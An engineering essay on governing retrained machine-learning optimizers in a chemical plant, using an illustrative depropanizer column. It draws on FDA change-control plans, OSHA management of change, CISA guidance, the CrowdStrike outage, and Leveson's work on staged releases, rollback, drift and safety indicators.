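The modification protocol covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. Developers must not have access to the test data while they build a new version. They compare the new version with the original device and the last modified one. If the new version fails a test, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release that version. The manufacturer may test again only if an investigation finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

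The impact assessment compares the unmodified device with versions that each have only one of the modifications. It then considers how the modifications affect one another and what they all do together.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples shows the limits of what a plan authorizes. Software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms. If a retrained version gives fewer false alarms and detects nearly as many real emergencies, the manufacturer can release it. In another case, the retrained version predicts instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new authorization to offer this feature, even though it may be an improvement, because the plan has no method for testing predictions.

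### What carries over to a plant

Most of this suits the depropanizer. If the plan covers only steady operation, the release approver can't use a retrained version during a startup without a separate review, even if that version handles startups well in simulation.

The rule on failed tests matters even more for a team that can retrain in an hour. If each unsafe version has a one in ten chance of passing the evaluation gate by luck, and a data scientist produces five unsafe versions by changing the random seed and retraining, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The plan should therefore count attempts and require an explanation for each failure before the next attempt.

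Reusing a test also weakens it. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will stop developers from learning too much about reused test data. At the depropanizer, a data scientist who has seen the results of 50 gate runs may tune the training to pass the test cases, perhaps without intending to. The process engineer can keep a few cases secret and replace them from time to time.

The FDA is an outside reviewer with legal powers, and a manufacturer that departs from its plan can have its products seized, whereas a plant's plan is reviewed by its own employees, often under the same manager as the people who want the update. The patient monitor is also easier to test than the depropanizer's optimizer, because developers can run a new version on recorded heart signals and score its alarms. The optimizer affects the readings it gets next, so developers can't fully test it on recordings.

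### Whether process safety law allows it

A plant's lawyer may object that an employer can't approve changes in advance. Congress wrote advance approval into the law on medical devices, but OSHA's workplace safety rule has no such provision. It exempts only replacements in kind, and the employer's procedures must address five matters, including the effect on safety, before any other change. When the reviewer signs a plan in January, nobody can yet state that effect for the version that will enter service in June, because that version doesn't exist.

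The two laws impose different duties. A device maker needs a government agency's permission for a significant change, and only a law can remove that requirement. An employer reviews its own changes under its written procedures, and OSHA's rule doesn't require a separate hazard study for each one. The plan can cover what all versions share, such as the hazards, limits and operating procedures. A one-page record before each release can then add the version's training dates, test results, time in service and the name of the person who authorized it.

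This answer holds only if someone completes the record for each version, because the rule contains no exemption for versions released without one. Even with the records, an inspector might disagree, since OSHA appears to have published nothing on retrained models. The plant should settle the question with its lawyers before relying on a plan.

Whatever the law allows, approving a plan has a practical drawback, because reviewers approve tests and limits rather than the model's weights. If the gate's simulation leaves out a fouled tray, every version released under the plan will have the same gap in its testing.

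### A plan for the depropanizer

The illustrative plan below applies to the column with its original separate limits on reflux and pressure.

| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | New weights, trained with the same code, inputs and objective on the last 90 days of data plus a stored set of hot-day readings; temporarily tighter setpoint limits during release |
| Frequency | At most one release every four weeks |
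| Acceptance tests | Pressure below 17.5 bar gauge with air at 39°C (C-7); vapor load at or below 20.9, which is 95% of the flooding load, in every gate case; good live readings from every input tag for 24 hours (C-8) |
| Limits on change | Mean pressure setpoint within 0.1 bar of the running version's and 0.3 bar of the reviewed baseline's; setpoint in each gate case within 0.5 bar of the baseline's |
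| Condition of the plant | All condenser fans working, no known tray damage, pressure trip not on bypass |
| Authority | Release approver for each version within the plan; MOC reviewer for anything else |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or at once if the SIS trips with the optimizer on or anyone modifies the condenser or trays |

Every permitted change needs a test that could block it. The FDA recommends a table that links each modification to the methods that support it, and a similar table for the plant would reveal any change without such a test. For example, if the plan also permitted "minor changes to the inputs", none of the tests would check what happens when a new input sticks at one value. The plant should then either add that test or remove the permission.

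The plan excludes changes to the objective, because a different flooding penalty can greatly alter the usual setpoints. It also excludes widening the limits beyond those reviewed. Tightening and restoring the limits during a release is also a model update, so the plan must explicitly permit it.

When the plan expires, the approver can't release new versions, but the current version keeps running. This effectively freezes the model, with the same risks as any long freeze. If the plan expires because somebody modified the condenser, the process engineer should decide that day whether the optimizer can stay on. After an ordinary 12-month expiry, taking a few weeks to decide would be reasonable.

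### Small steps that add up

The plan has two limits on the mean pressure setpoint because a limit on the change in each update doesn't limit the total change over many updates. If each update may move the mean by 0.1 bar, eight updates can take it from 16.0 to 16.8 bar, which cuts the margin to the alarm from 1.5 to 0.7 bar.

| Update | Mean pressure setpoint (bar) | Change from predecessor | Change from reviewed baseline | Result under the plan |
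|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Release |
| 2 | 16.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Release |
| 3 | 16.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Release |
| 4 | 16.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | Full MOC review |

The fourth update goes to review because it exceeds the limit of 0.3 bar from the reviewed baseline. At that point, the column still has a margin of 1.2 bar under the third update.

To calculate the means, an engineer should run both versions on the same stored readings. Setpoints from actual service reflect the weather as well as the model, so a version that served in August might seem to have drifted when only the weather had changed.

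Opposite changes can also cancel out in a mean. A version that sets 15.2 bar for 12 hours at night and 16.8 bar for 12 hours by day has a mean of 16.0 bar, but it runs closer to flooding at night and closer to the alarm in the afternoon. The separate limit of 0.5 bar in each gate case would catch this version, provided the cases include both day and night conditions.

Drift can resume after the review. If the reviewer approves the fourth version, it becomes the new reviewed baseline at 16.4 bar, and three more updates can raise the setpoint to 16.7 without another review. The eighth, at 16.8, goes to a second review, but it is only 0.4 bar above the latest baseline. US device law could allow similar drift. A manufacturer seeking clearance by comparing its device with an earlier one must use the earlier device's version from before any changes made under a plan. But once the FDA has cleared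 a changed version in a later application, manufacturers can use that version for comparison too. The depropanizer's reviewers should therefore return to the original hazard review each time and check whether its estimate, that the pressure would reach 18.5 bar once in 10 years, still holds at the new setpoint.

### Five stages of release

A version that passes the acceptance tests should take control of the column in stages. Each stage gives it more authority and can expose faults that the earlier ones missed.

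| Stage | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal | Who may stop it | What to tell operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay on stored data (1 day) | Setpoints that differ from the baseline's | How the column would have responded to them | Evaluation gate, data scientist | Nothing yet |
| Shadow running (7 days) | Missing tags, slow calculations, odd setpoints in this week's conditions | How the version reacts to the results of its own setpoints | Data scientist, process engineer, release approver | A version is under test and controls nothing |
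| Operator-confirmed moves (2 days) | The column's response to single moves, operators' objections | Behavior at the normal 5-minute pace | Operator, or anyone named above | What the version will do differently, when to refuse a move |
| Narrow limits (7 days) | Behavior under its own control near normal operation | Behavior in the rest of the permitted band | Operator, process engineer, release approver | The temporary limits, when to switch the optimizer off |
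| Full service | Behavior in whatever conditions occur | Anything about conditions that have not occurred yet | Operator, process engineer, release approver | Version number, end of the temporary limits, whom to call |

Anyone in the fourth column can stop a release without asking permission, but only the release approver can restart it or move it to the next stage.

The four stages before full service take 17 days, which is too long for a weekly cycle, so the plan allows only one release every four weeks. The team can still retrain weekly, but most versions will go no further than replay. A version's newest training data are at least 17 days old when it enters full service. If a condenser fan fails, the process engineer should therefore lower the reflux limit the same day rather than wait for a new version that accounts for the failure.

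*Replay* here means running a finished version on stored readings and recording the setpoints it would have chosen. (Adding old readings to the training data is also called replay, but it is a different procedure.) The engineer should choose readings that the team kept out of training. Replay can cover last summer's hottest afternoons in minutes, but each stored reading comes from a column that another version was controlling. If the new version would have cut reflux at 13:00, the stored reading at 13:05 doesn't show the effect of that cut.

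Shadow running has the same weakness with live data. Suppose a version always outputs a pressure setpoint 0.1 bar above the present one, because slightly higher pressure was associated with slightly higher earnings in its training data. During shadow running, the old version holds the column at 16.0 bar. The new one outputs 16.1 bar 2,016 times in a week, and the log shows a small, constant difference. In full service, each move becomes the starting point for the next, and the setpoint climbs to its limit of 16.8 bar in eight writes, or about 40 minutes. The same version would pass replay and the plan's 0.1 bar limit. A gate case could catch the problem earlier, but only if the simulation lets the version control the column for an hour or more.

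The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in six other countries recommend a similar order of testing in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), their voluntary guidance for owners of critical infrastructure. "Operational technology" means the computers and devices, such as a DCS, that monitor or control physical equipment. Testing should start on systems built for that purpose and continue on more realistic ones, possibly with real control hardware attached. Only then should the AI system go into production for further tests. The agencies also advise owners to validate models in simulation before deployment and to keep validating them afterward.

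They recommend caution with AI that acts directly on control, because a problem can grow before operators notice it, and advise owners to limit such control when no human is in the loop. Taken strictly, this advice discourages the closed-loop optimizers that several plants already run. It does support a stage in which an operator confirms each move. Operators at ENEOS Materials did this for six months before the learned controller there acted alone.

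Confirmation works only at a pace that people can manage. At two setpoints every 5 minutes, an operator would face 288 requests in a 12-hour shift and would soon accept them without thinking. One pair of setpoints an hour makes 24 requests, which leaves time to think about each. But at this pace, the stage can't show how the version behaves when it acts every 5 minutes. The plant should record every refusal with its reason, because two quiet days may only mean that the operators refused the bad moves.

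#### When narrower limits are more dangerous

For the fourth stage, an engineer might limit reflux to between 57 and 63 tonnes an hour and pressure to between 15.8 and 16.2 bar, a tight band around normal operation. Within these limits, the column is closest to flooding at a reflux of 63 tonnes an hour and a pressure of 15.8 bar, where the vapor load is 83 ÷ √16.8 = 20.2, or 92% of the flooding load. The version that always outputs a 0.1 bar increase would reach 16.2 bar within 10 minutes and stay there, where the engineer can see it.

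On a 39°C afternoon, however, this band is dangerous. Cutting reflux to 50 would safely keep the pressure at 17.3 bar. The version would make this cut, but the temporary limit stops it at 57. The condenser must then handle 77 tonnes an hour, which requires a temperature difference of 77 ÷ 5 = 15.4 degrees between the propane and the air. The propane therefore condenses at 54.4°C, and the pressure rises to about 17.8 bar, which is above the alarm.

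The engineer should tighten a limit only on the side where moving further adds risk. For reflux, that means a range of 50 to 63. Pressure is harder to limit because moving it in either direction adds risk, so a tight band around 16.0 bar is reasonable. The FDA's question about how one modification affects another helps reviewers find this kind of problem, since the new weights and the temporary limits each look safe on their own.

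#### What the operators need to hear

A notice that reads only "version 43 is live" doesn't help an operator decide whether to intervene. A better one would be: "From 10:00 today the optimizer will usually hold reflux about 3 tonnes an hour higher at night. Until next Monday it can't set reflux above 63. Switch it off if the pressure passes 17.0 bar and is still rising." The version number should also appear beside the setpoints on the operator's screen, as the FDA suggests for the results a device displays.

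Notices should describe only the version in service. The FDA warns manufacturers against labeling that describes changes the user's version doesn't yet have. During shadow running, an operator who sees the new version's setpoints on an unmarked display could mistake them for the column's actual setpoints.

### Introducing a controller in phases at Fadhili

A plant can also stage a release by equipment. Yokogawa says it introduced its learned agents at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia in three phases, optimizing one section after another until the agents controlled the core process of the acid gas removal unit. The company first trained the agents in a simulator it had built of the plant. After evaluating their reliability, it connected them to the Yokogawa control system already at the site so that the plant's safety functions would still apply.

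Yokogawa also claims about 5% lower power use, a steadier process and much less manual intervention by operators. These are the seller's initial results, as are the savings in steam and amine. The phases cover the agents' first introduction, and the company's announcement includes no procedure for releasing later versions. The announcement is evidence that a large plant has accepted staging, but it doesn't show which phase, if any, caught a fault.

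On the depropanizer, the equivalent would be to give a new version one setpoint at a time. If it controls only reflux while the pressure setpoint stays at 16.0 bar, the highest permitted reflux brings the column to 99% of its flooding load at the normal feed, so the column doesn't quite flood. But letting the version control only one setpoint doesn't reveal which pairs of reflux and pressure it would set.

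### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that put more than 8 million Windows computers into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The update contained no AI model, but it is relevant here because it had passed several layers of testing. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reconstructs what happened.

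CrowdStrike's program on each computer looks for signs of attack by comparing activity with patterns, which arrive in frequent data files. In February 2024 the company added a new type of pattern with 21 fields, but the code that used those patterns supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed because the tests put a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field. The program therefore never looked for the missing value. The first several releases of real patterns also had a wildcard there, and all worked.

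The update of 19 July was the first to put a real condition in the 21st field. A checking program approved it on the assumption that the 21st value would be there. When the computers tried to read that value, they read past the end of the list and crashed.

Both the mismatch and the false reassurance have close equivalents at the depropanizer. In U8, the case of the renamed tag, the gate and the new version rest on the same wrong assumption. A series of weekly versions can work well all spring without any of them having run on a hot day.

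CrowdStrike stresses that the update files contained configuration data and no code. Some people would describe a model's new weights as data too. Microsoft's certification process had tested each release of CrowdStrike's Windows program with the data files current at the time, but later files could change the program's behavior without a new certification. A plant that reviews the optimizer's software once and lets new weights through as routine data would have the same weakness.

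After the failure, CrowdStrike added a test with a real condition for every field and a check that stops the program from reading past the end of the list. It also began releasing new patterns to successively larger groups of computers, waiting between groups, and let customers choose when and where to install them. If it had released the faulty patterns in stages like this, only computers in the first group would have crashed.

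That kind of staging works less well for a plant. There is only one depropanizer, so the owner can't try a version on 1% of it. A vendor with dozens of sites could release to one site first, but another site may have a weaker condenser or hotter summers. The CrowdStrike fault also appeared at once, whereas a bad model version may run for months before the weather exposes it. With only one column, the owner can instead increase the version's authority over it gradually, as in the five stages above. To find faults that depend on the weather, the owner has to simulate conditions the plant hasn't yet had.

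### When rollback is unsafe

A plan needs criteria for withdrawing a version as well as for releasing one. The FDA only asks whether there will be criteria or a plan for returning devices to an earlier version. At the depropanizer, the approver could withdraw a version after any SIS trip while the optimizer was on, or after the pressure rose past 17.0 bar seven times in a week. Seven is the threshold that separates a normal alarm rate from a tripled one.

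Choosing which version to return to is harder. CISA recommends maintaining a known good state so that owners can tell when to restore a system from a backup. An office computer's backup from last month is usually still good, but a model version is good only for a particular column in a particular condition. Restoring an earlier version doesn't return the column to the condition it was in then.

Suppose the approver rolls back to the reviewed baseline on a 39°C day, after one of the five condenser fans has failed. The baseline sets reflux at 50, as it did in the review. With four fans, the condenser can handle only 4 tonnes an hour for each degree that the propane is hotter than the air, so 70 tonnes an hour requires a difference of 70 ÷ 4 = 17.5 degrees. The propane therefore condenses at 56.5°C, which corresponds to about 18.7 bar. That pressure would trip the column, even though the same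 version passed the review at 17.3 bar.

Changes to the control system can be just as harmful. C-8 blocks a rollback to a version that needs a renamed tag. But a signal's meaning can change while its name stays the same, for instance when a technician moves the air-temperature sensor from direct sun into the shade. The readings still look good, so C-8 doesn't detect the problem. Somebody has to check the list of instrument work since the old version's release against that version's inputs.

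A partial rollback is another danger. The optimizer scales temperatures before passing them to the network, and each version of the network has its own scaling numbers. Suppose the baseline version subtracts 15 from the air temperature, the newer version subtracts 20, and both then divide by 10. The release software restores the baseline's weights but leaves the newer scaling file in place.

1. The air is at 39°C, and the newer scaling turns this into (39 − 20) ÷ 10 = 1.9.
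2. The baseline's weights treat 1.9 as 15 + 1.9 × 10 = 34°C.
3. At 34°C the baseline normally holds reflux at 70, which would give a pressure of 16.9 bar.
4. The air is really at 39°C, so the pressure rises toward 18.9 bar and the SIS trips.

Restoring only some of a model's files can leave a mismatch even when each file is correct on its own, as with the two parts of CrowdStrike's software that were built for different numbers of fields. The plant can avoid this by storing the weights, scaling, input list, objective and limits as one package and restoring them together. But restoring old limits can bring back a hazard if the process engineer has since lowered the reflux limit because of damaged trays. The release software should keep whichever limit is stricter and flag any difference for the engineer to resolve.

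Switching back to the old version can disturb the column. If the withdrawn version set the pressure at 16.8 bar and the old one sets it at 16.0, the setpoint falls by 0.8 bar in a single step. As the pressure drops, some of the liquid on the trays boils, which adds vapor, and the vapor becomes less dense. Both effects push the column toward flooding. The release software should move the setpoints gradually, with an operator watching.

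The plant can prepare for these problems before it needs a rollback. Each week, the evaluation gate can retest the fallback version with the current number of fans and tray condition. The fallback can also run continuously in shadow, which shows within minutes if a tag disappears. If it fails either check, the approver should find out during normal operation that there is no version to go back to.

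Until the approver has a version that passes, the fallback is to switch the optimizer off. CISA recommends setting thresholds for returning to control without AI, such as the point at which the outputs no longer meet safety requirements. It also tells owners to add ways of bypassing the AI to their existing safety procedures. Switching the optimizer off is quicker than any rollback and needs no compatible model, but it leaves the last setpoints in the DCS. If the bad version set reflux at 70 on a hot afternoon, the setpoint stays at 70 until somebody changes it.

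The operator therefore needs written setpoints to enter after switching off the optimizer. On the illustrative column with every fan working, a reflux of 50 and a pressure of 16.0 bar are suitable up to about 39.6°C, and above that the operator also has to cut the feed. With one fan out, the gap is 17.5 degrees at a reflux of 50, so the pressure reaches the alarm at an air temperature of about 53.6 − 17.5 = 36.1°C. The procedure needs to include both the 39.6°C and 36.1°C limits. Operators also need practice at running the column by hand, because after years under an optimizer, few people on shift may remember how.

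## Keeping the model and the plant in step

Staged releases and tested fallbacks deal with changes to the model, but the plant also changes while the model stays the same. Technicians clean a condenser, the owner buys a different feed, or trays wear out, and the deployed model keeps choosing setpoints for the column as it was in the training data.

Leveson calls this kind of mismatch asynchronous evolution, a term from the accident researcher Leplat. It occurs when one part of a system changes, through deliberate modification or slow deterioration, and another part doesn't get the matching change it needs. For example, the Ariane 5 rocket flew a different trajectory from the Ariane 4 but kept the same inertial reference software, which tracks the rocket's motion. The new trajectory violated an assumption in that software, and the rocket was lost shortly after launch.

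The original hazard analysis for heart pacemakers assumed that patients would be adults, lying quietly while a doctor programmed the device. Doctors later began to use pacemakers in children, so the analysis needed to be reviewed. Leveson concludes that people can keep controls up to date only if they can find the assumptions behind them, so somebody has to write those assumptions down.

### Planned and unplanned change

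Leveson separates planned changes from unplanned ones. Management of change (MOC) procedures are meant for the planned ones. At Flixborough, a chemical plant in England, a process modification caused a reactor to crack. The company removed the reactor for repair and put a temporary pipe in its place without a proper hazard analysis, and the plant later exploded. Most industries have MOC procedures, but Leveson takes the large number of accidents after unreviewed changes as a sign that many companies don't enforce them.

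Nobody fills in a form for unplanned changes, such as equipment fouling or people adapting how they work. Leveson notes that people lower their estimate of a risk after a period of success, so an unsafe habit needs a quick response once someone finds it. At the depropanizer, operators who have seen the optimizer cope with several hot days might start switching it off at 17.4 bar instead of the 17.0 bar in their instructions.

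Some maintenance falls between the two. Plant staff schedule a cleaning or a calibration weeks ahead, but they don't treat it as a change because it only restores the equipment to its design condition. But the model learned from the last 90 days of operation, and the restored equipment may behave quite differently from how it did then.

### Three changes at the depropanizer

**Cleaning the condenser** is safe at first but can become dangerous months later. Suppose fouling has cut the condenser's capacity from 5 to 4.55 tonnes an hour per degree of gap between propane and air, and the running version of the model has learned the lower figure. On a 36°C afternoon after the cleaning, this version predicts that a reflux of 60 tonnes an hour would need a gap of 80 ÷ 4.55 = 17.6 degrees and raise the pressure to 17.5 bar. The clean condenser needs only 16 degrees, which gives 16.9 bar. The model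 therefore sets less reflux than it could, which costs money but does no harm.

The condenser then starts to foul again. If it loses 0.005 tonnes an hour per degree each day, its capacity falls back to 4.55 after 90 days. Capacity averages about 4.78 over that 90-day window, so a version trained on the window's readings overestimates the cooling. In air at 39°C with reflux at 50, it predicts about 17.5 bar, but the column reaches 17.8. The error has gone from 0.6 bar on the safe side to 0.3 bar on the dangerous side, and a report that gives only its size would show an improvement.

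The question "Will this equipment perform differently from the last 90 days, even if the job only restores its design?" would have alerted the update team. The plant would probably not open an MOC form for a cleaning, so the question has to be on the maintenance work order too.

**A recalibrated analyzer** causes errors in a network trained on its old readings. Suppose one of the optimizer's inputs is the butane content of the propane product, which may be at most 2.0%. The analyzer has read 0.5 percentage points low for a year, and the network has learned from laboratory results that a reading of 1.5% means 2.0%. When a technician corrects the analyzer, it reads 2.0%, which the network converts to 2.5%. If removing each 0.1 point of butane takes 2 tonnes an hour of reflux, the optimizer raises reflux from 60 to 70 tonnes an hour, which takes the column from 88% to 99% of its flooding load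 at 16.0 bar.

The error appears as a rise in reflux soon after the technician's visit, although the feed and weather have not changed. The analyzer's readings also match the laboratory's for the first time in a year, which most people would take as good news. The useful question is whether any stored signal will read differently after this job under the same column conditions.

The data scientist can subtract 0.5 from the new readings before they reach the network, but this change is itself a model update. The retraining job must also add 0.5 to the older readings in its window, or for 90 days it will train on a mix of readings with two different offsets. Somebody has to remove the subtraction at the moment a version trained with the corrected older readings enters service.

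A new feed can be mistaken for a dirty condenser because both can raise the column's pressure. Suppose a new supplier's feed contains more ethane. Ethane is lighter than propane and leaves with it at the top of the column, so at any given pressure the vapor there now condenses at a temperature 3 degrees lower. In air at 34°C with reflux at 60, the vapor has to condense at 50°C. The old vapor did so at 16.0 bar, but the new vapor needs 17.3 bar, the pressure at which the old vapor condensed at 53°C. On a 39°C day, even a reflux of 50 now gives 18.5 bar, so the August baseline, which passed its hot-weather test at 17.3 bar, would trip the column.

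Like fouling, ethane raises the pressure above the prediction only on warm afternoons. An engineer can tell the two apart by the vapor temperature, which at 17.3 bar is 53°C if the condenser is dirty and 50°C if ethane is the cause. But if the data-cleaning step keeps high-pressure readings only when the temperature matches, it will delete the readings caused by ethane as instrument faults.

A new feed may well get an MOC form, but the form is likely to include a question about whether the feed is within the plant's design range. A feed can be within that range and still be outside the range of the running version's training data, so the form should include a question about the training data too. Only the update team can answer that question, so the form has to go to them.

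### The ENEOS controller across a shutdown

Yokogawa has given differing accounts of what happened to the learned controller at ENEOS Materials after plant modifications during a maintenance shutdown. In 2023 it announced that the same model had stayed in use, which would make the controller a counterexample. But its *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that a new version "with even higher stability" started in April 2022, after the shutdown. Yokogawa had modified it using information on the controller's behavior and data analyses from ENEOS.

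The two accounts may be compatible. The engineers may have found that the old version still worked and then replaced it with a better one, or "the same model" may mean the same design with some adjustments. Neither account describes what changed in the plant or how anyone tested the old version after the change, so the case is poor evidence that a model can safely stay unchanged when the plant changes.

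A manager at ENEOS, quoted by Control Global from a talk at Yokogawa's own conference, said the controller had run for several years, including through shutdowns, without model-related problems, despite daily changes in feed composition and a seasonal temperature swing of about 40°C. This record is better evidence for the whole arrangement, including the people who revise the model.

In the Yokogawa account, staff also said that if a new model failed they could go "right back" to the current one. That works only while the current model still fits the column. During the first 35-day run, operators phoned a manager several times to ask whether they could stop the AI. A hazard review at any plant may therefore be wrong to assume that operators will switch the optimizer off without asking, even if the procedure allows it.

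### From assumptions to indicators

A plant can look for such failed assumptions before they cause an accident. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) defines a leading indicator as a warning sign that a safety assumption has failed or become dangerously weak. Leveson argues that decades of work on general indicators, such as maintenance backlog, have achieved little, and that each system needs its own indicators.

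Leveson's first example is the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, where a toxic gas release in 1984 was one of the worst industrial accidents in history. The plant's design relied on refrigeration to keep a reactive chemical cool. When the refrigeration unit was off, the high-temperature alarm's threshold was raised to match, which removed the early warning. An audit two years before the accident had reported many of the faults behind it, but the company never fixed them. A plant therefore needs both a way to get warnings and someone to act on them.

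Applied to the depropanizer, the method has six steps:

1. Write down the assumptions behind the hazard analysis and the controls. The contexts of the unsafe control actions, the loss scenarios and the responsibilities in the control structure supply most of them.
2. Ask whether each assumption could plausibly fail during the system's life.
3. Build in whatever keeps the assumption true, which Leveson calls a shaping action. Release software that blocks a version with a missing tag is one.
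4. Prepare for the assumption to fail, with what Leveson calls a hedging action, such as written setpoints for running without the optimizer.
5. List the events that should trigger a check, called signposts. The end of a shutdown, a new feed contract and the first forecast above 30°C would all qualify.
6. For each indicator, record the assumption, how and when somebody will check it, and what they will do if it has failed.

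The second step deliberately avoids probabilities because estimates can be badly wrong. Boeing expected one type of battery failure on its 787 airliner once in 10 million flight hours, and it happened twice in the first 52,000. Leveson instead keeps every assumption that could fail and drops only those that couldn't. This makes it harder to dismiss a danger early on, but it doesn't help a plant with a long list decide what to check first. Leveson suggests ranking by the severity of the hazard, which works poorly for the depropanizer because each of its two hazards can lead to all three losses.

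The plant should write down in advance how it will respond when a measurement crosses a threshold, because people tend to explain away bad news that conflicts with their other goals. Each check also needs someone responsible for it. The two aircraft that collided over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002 both had a system that warns pilots of a collision and tells them how to avoid it. Its designers assumed that airlines trained pilots to follow the system even if ground controllers told them otherwise. One airline hadn't trained its pilots to do this for a long time, and apparently nobody was responsible for checking.

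### A register for the update pipeline

The thresholds below are illustrative, like the column.

| No. | Assumption | Indicator and when to check it | Threshold | Owner | Prepared response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | The condenser performs as it did in the training data | Measured minus predicted pressure, averaged over the last 8 hours with air above 30°C; daily | +0.3 bar | Process engineer | Lower the reflux limit that day; inspect fans and condenser |
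| A2 | Each input means what it meant in training | Gap between analyzer and laboratory, against its average in the training data; at every laboratory result | Change of 0.3 percentage points | Instrument engineer | Have the optimizer switched off until the data scientist corrects the input |
| A3 | The feed resembles the training data | Ethane and propane in the feed sample; daily | Any result outside the training range | Process engineer | Lower the reflux limit; rerun the gate cases with the new feed |
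| A4 | The update team hears about plant changes | Share of plant MOCs checked for effect on the model; monthly | Below 100% | MOC reviewer | Stop releases until somebody has checked the rest |
| A5 | The update team learns from trips | Days from an SIS trip to its review by the update team; after every trip | More than 7 | Safety department | Stop releases; have the plant manager call the review |
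| A6 | Operators switch the optimizer off when their instructions say so | Pressure rises during which it stayed on until the alarm; monthly | 2 | Shift supervisor | Ask the crews why; practice switching off |
| A7 | The fallback version suits the column | Gate test with the present fans and trays; weekly | 1 failure | Release approver | Tell operators that rollback is unavailable; confirm the written setpoints |
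| A8 | MOC reviews are quick enough that nobody avoids them | Average time from request to decision; monthly | 10 working days | Plant manager | Add reviewers; look for updates released without a decision |

A1 uses the signed error and excludes cool hours, so it would detect the condenser fouling again after its cleaning. If the hourly errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.3 bar, the average of eight would reach +0.3 bar by chance in about one in 400 checks. Real errors on the same afternoon are similar, so false alarms would be more frequent, though probably still tolerable.

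A2 is slow because it has to wait for the laboratory, so the question on the work order has to catch most recalibrations first.

The threshold for A4 is 100% because a single unchecked form can be the one that matters. If the plant raised 12 MOCs in a month and somebody checked 11, the score is 92%, but the twelfth may be the one that covers the new feed. A5 uses seven days because that is the time until the next retrain, which may delete the trip readings.

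A8 adapts Leveson's NASA example, in which slow reviews by an independent technical authority could lead engineers to bypass that authority. The owners of A4, A5 and A8 are outside the update team because Leveson advises against leaving such checks to people under pressure to deliver.

### Whether such indicators work

The evidence is thin. Leveson describes a trial in which Dokas and colleagues used a related method at a drinking-water treatment plant. They identified 43 warning signs, of which the plant already used 6. Managers and staff considered 14 important enough to add to their safety management system. The trial shows that a systematic search can find signs that experienced people had missed, but it doesn't show that the plant became safer.

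Leveson also documented the assumptions behind an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and Leveson and Thomas say this took a few months of spare time. That suggests the work is feasible, though Leveson concedes that the experience is not scientific proof.

Airlines have shown interest too. *Monitoring safety during airline operations* (2017), an MIT thesis, uses STPA and its assumptions to decide what to look for among the more than 1,000 parameters recorded on each flight. In *Introducing STAMP-Based Leading Indicators of Organizational Safety Risk to an Airline*, Braganza and Hirsch (2025) demonstrated such indicators at a workshop, but used only fictitious data.

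The register could turn into mere paperwork. Leveson and Thomas describe a "paperwork culture", in which people believe that documents make a product safe, and a separate group writes many analyses that hardly affect design or operation. A4 is especially vulnerable because anyone can reach 100% by ticking "no effect" on every form.

The manager can test for this by looking at the answers. If the update team reviewed 60 MOCs and work orders in a year and found no effect on the model, even though technicians cleaned the condenser twice, nobody is really checking. The manager can also ask each owner what they did the last time the indicator crossed its threshold.

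Routine waivers can make a register useless even if the checks are honest. By the time NASA lost the Space Shuttle Columbia, it was regularly waiving more than 3,000 potentially critical failure modes, and more than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. By Leveson's account, SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety program, has waived its requirements only once, in 1967, for a submarine that was lost with its crew within a year. That doesn't prove the waiver caused the loss, but the program's record since then suggests that a strict rule is workable. At the depropanizer, a second waiver of the same threshold could require the MOC reviewer to decide whether the optimizer stays on.

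### Returning operating data to the analysis

Every indicator in the register comes from an assumption that somebody thought of. *Active STPA*, an MIT dissertation (Silva Castilho, 2019), proposes a way to find assumptions that analysts missed. Analysts compare events in operation with the existing STPA. When they find a discrepancy, they re-examine the STPA's assumptions and look for new defenses. The aim is to notice a drift toward higher risk before an accident.

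Suppose the pressure at the depropanizer rises to 17.3 bar on a 34°C afternoon after the new feed arrives. The analyst searches the twelve unsafe control actions for one that explains it. U1 and U2 come close, but both concern a condenser that has lost capacity, and this condenser is clean. The event therefore needs a new entry:

- U13: The process engineer does not lower the reflux limit when the feed contains more ethane than the training data [H-1].

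The new entry leads to a new constraint, a gate case with ethane in the feed, and indicator A3. If the event had matched an existing entry, the analyst would ask why that entry's constraint hadn't prevented it. A pressure rise that operators stopped before it caused a trip, or a week of unexplained prediction errors, is also enough to start the comparison.

### Auditing one version and one trip

An audit shows whether the records describe what people do. SUBSAFE accepts only "objective quality evidence", meaning facts that somebody can verify by observation, measurement or test. By that standard, a reviewer's memory of approving a version doesn't count. The auditor, not the update team, should choose which version to trace, preferably one released soon after a shutdown.

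The first trace runs backward from the running model:

1. Read the version number from the optimizer itself and compare it with the release log.
2. Find who promoted the version and when. Rerun one of its gate cases and see whether the pressure matches the record.
3. Find the MOC record or the plan that covered the release. Check its conditions for that day, such as working fans and a pressure trip not on bypass, against the maintenance and bypass logs.
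4. Retrieve the training data. Check the dates and air temperatures, and look at what the cleaning step deleted.
5. List every MOC, cleaning and calibration since the start of those data, and find out whether the update team checked each one.

The second trace runs forward from a trip:

1. Take the time of the trip from the SIS's own record, since an incident report may be incomplete.
2. Establish which version was running, whether it was on and which setpoints it had computed.
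3. Look for the readings from the climb in pressure in the next training set.
4. Find the date of the update team's review and its decision. "No retrain" is acceptable if the record gives a reason that still makes sense.
5. Check that the decision took effect. If the team retrained the model to cut reflux in hot weather, run the new version at 39°C and see whether it does.

If the hazard review was right that the pressure reaches 18.5 bar only once in 10 years, the auditor will have no trip to trace in about nine years out of ten. In those years, the auditor can trace a high-pressure alarm through the same five steps, using the time recorded in the alarm log.
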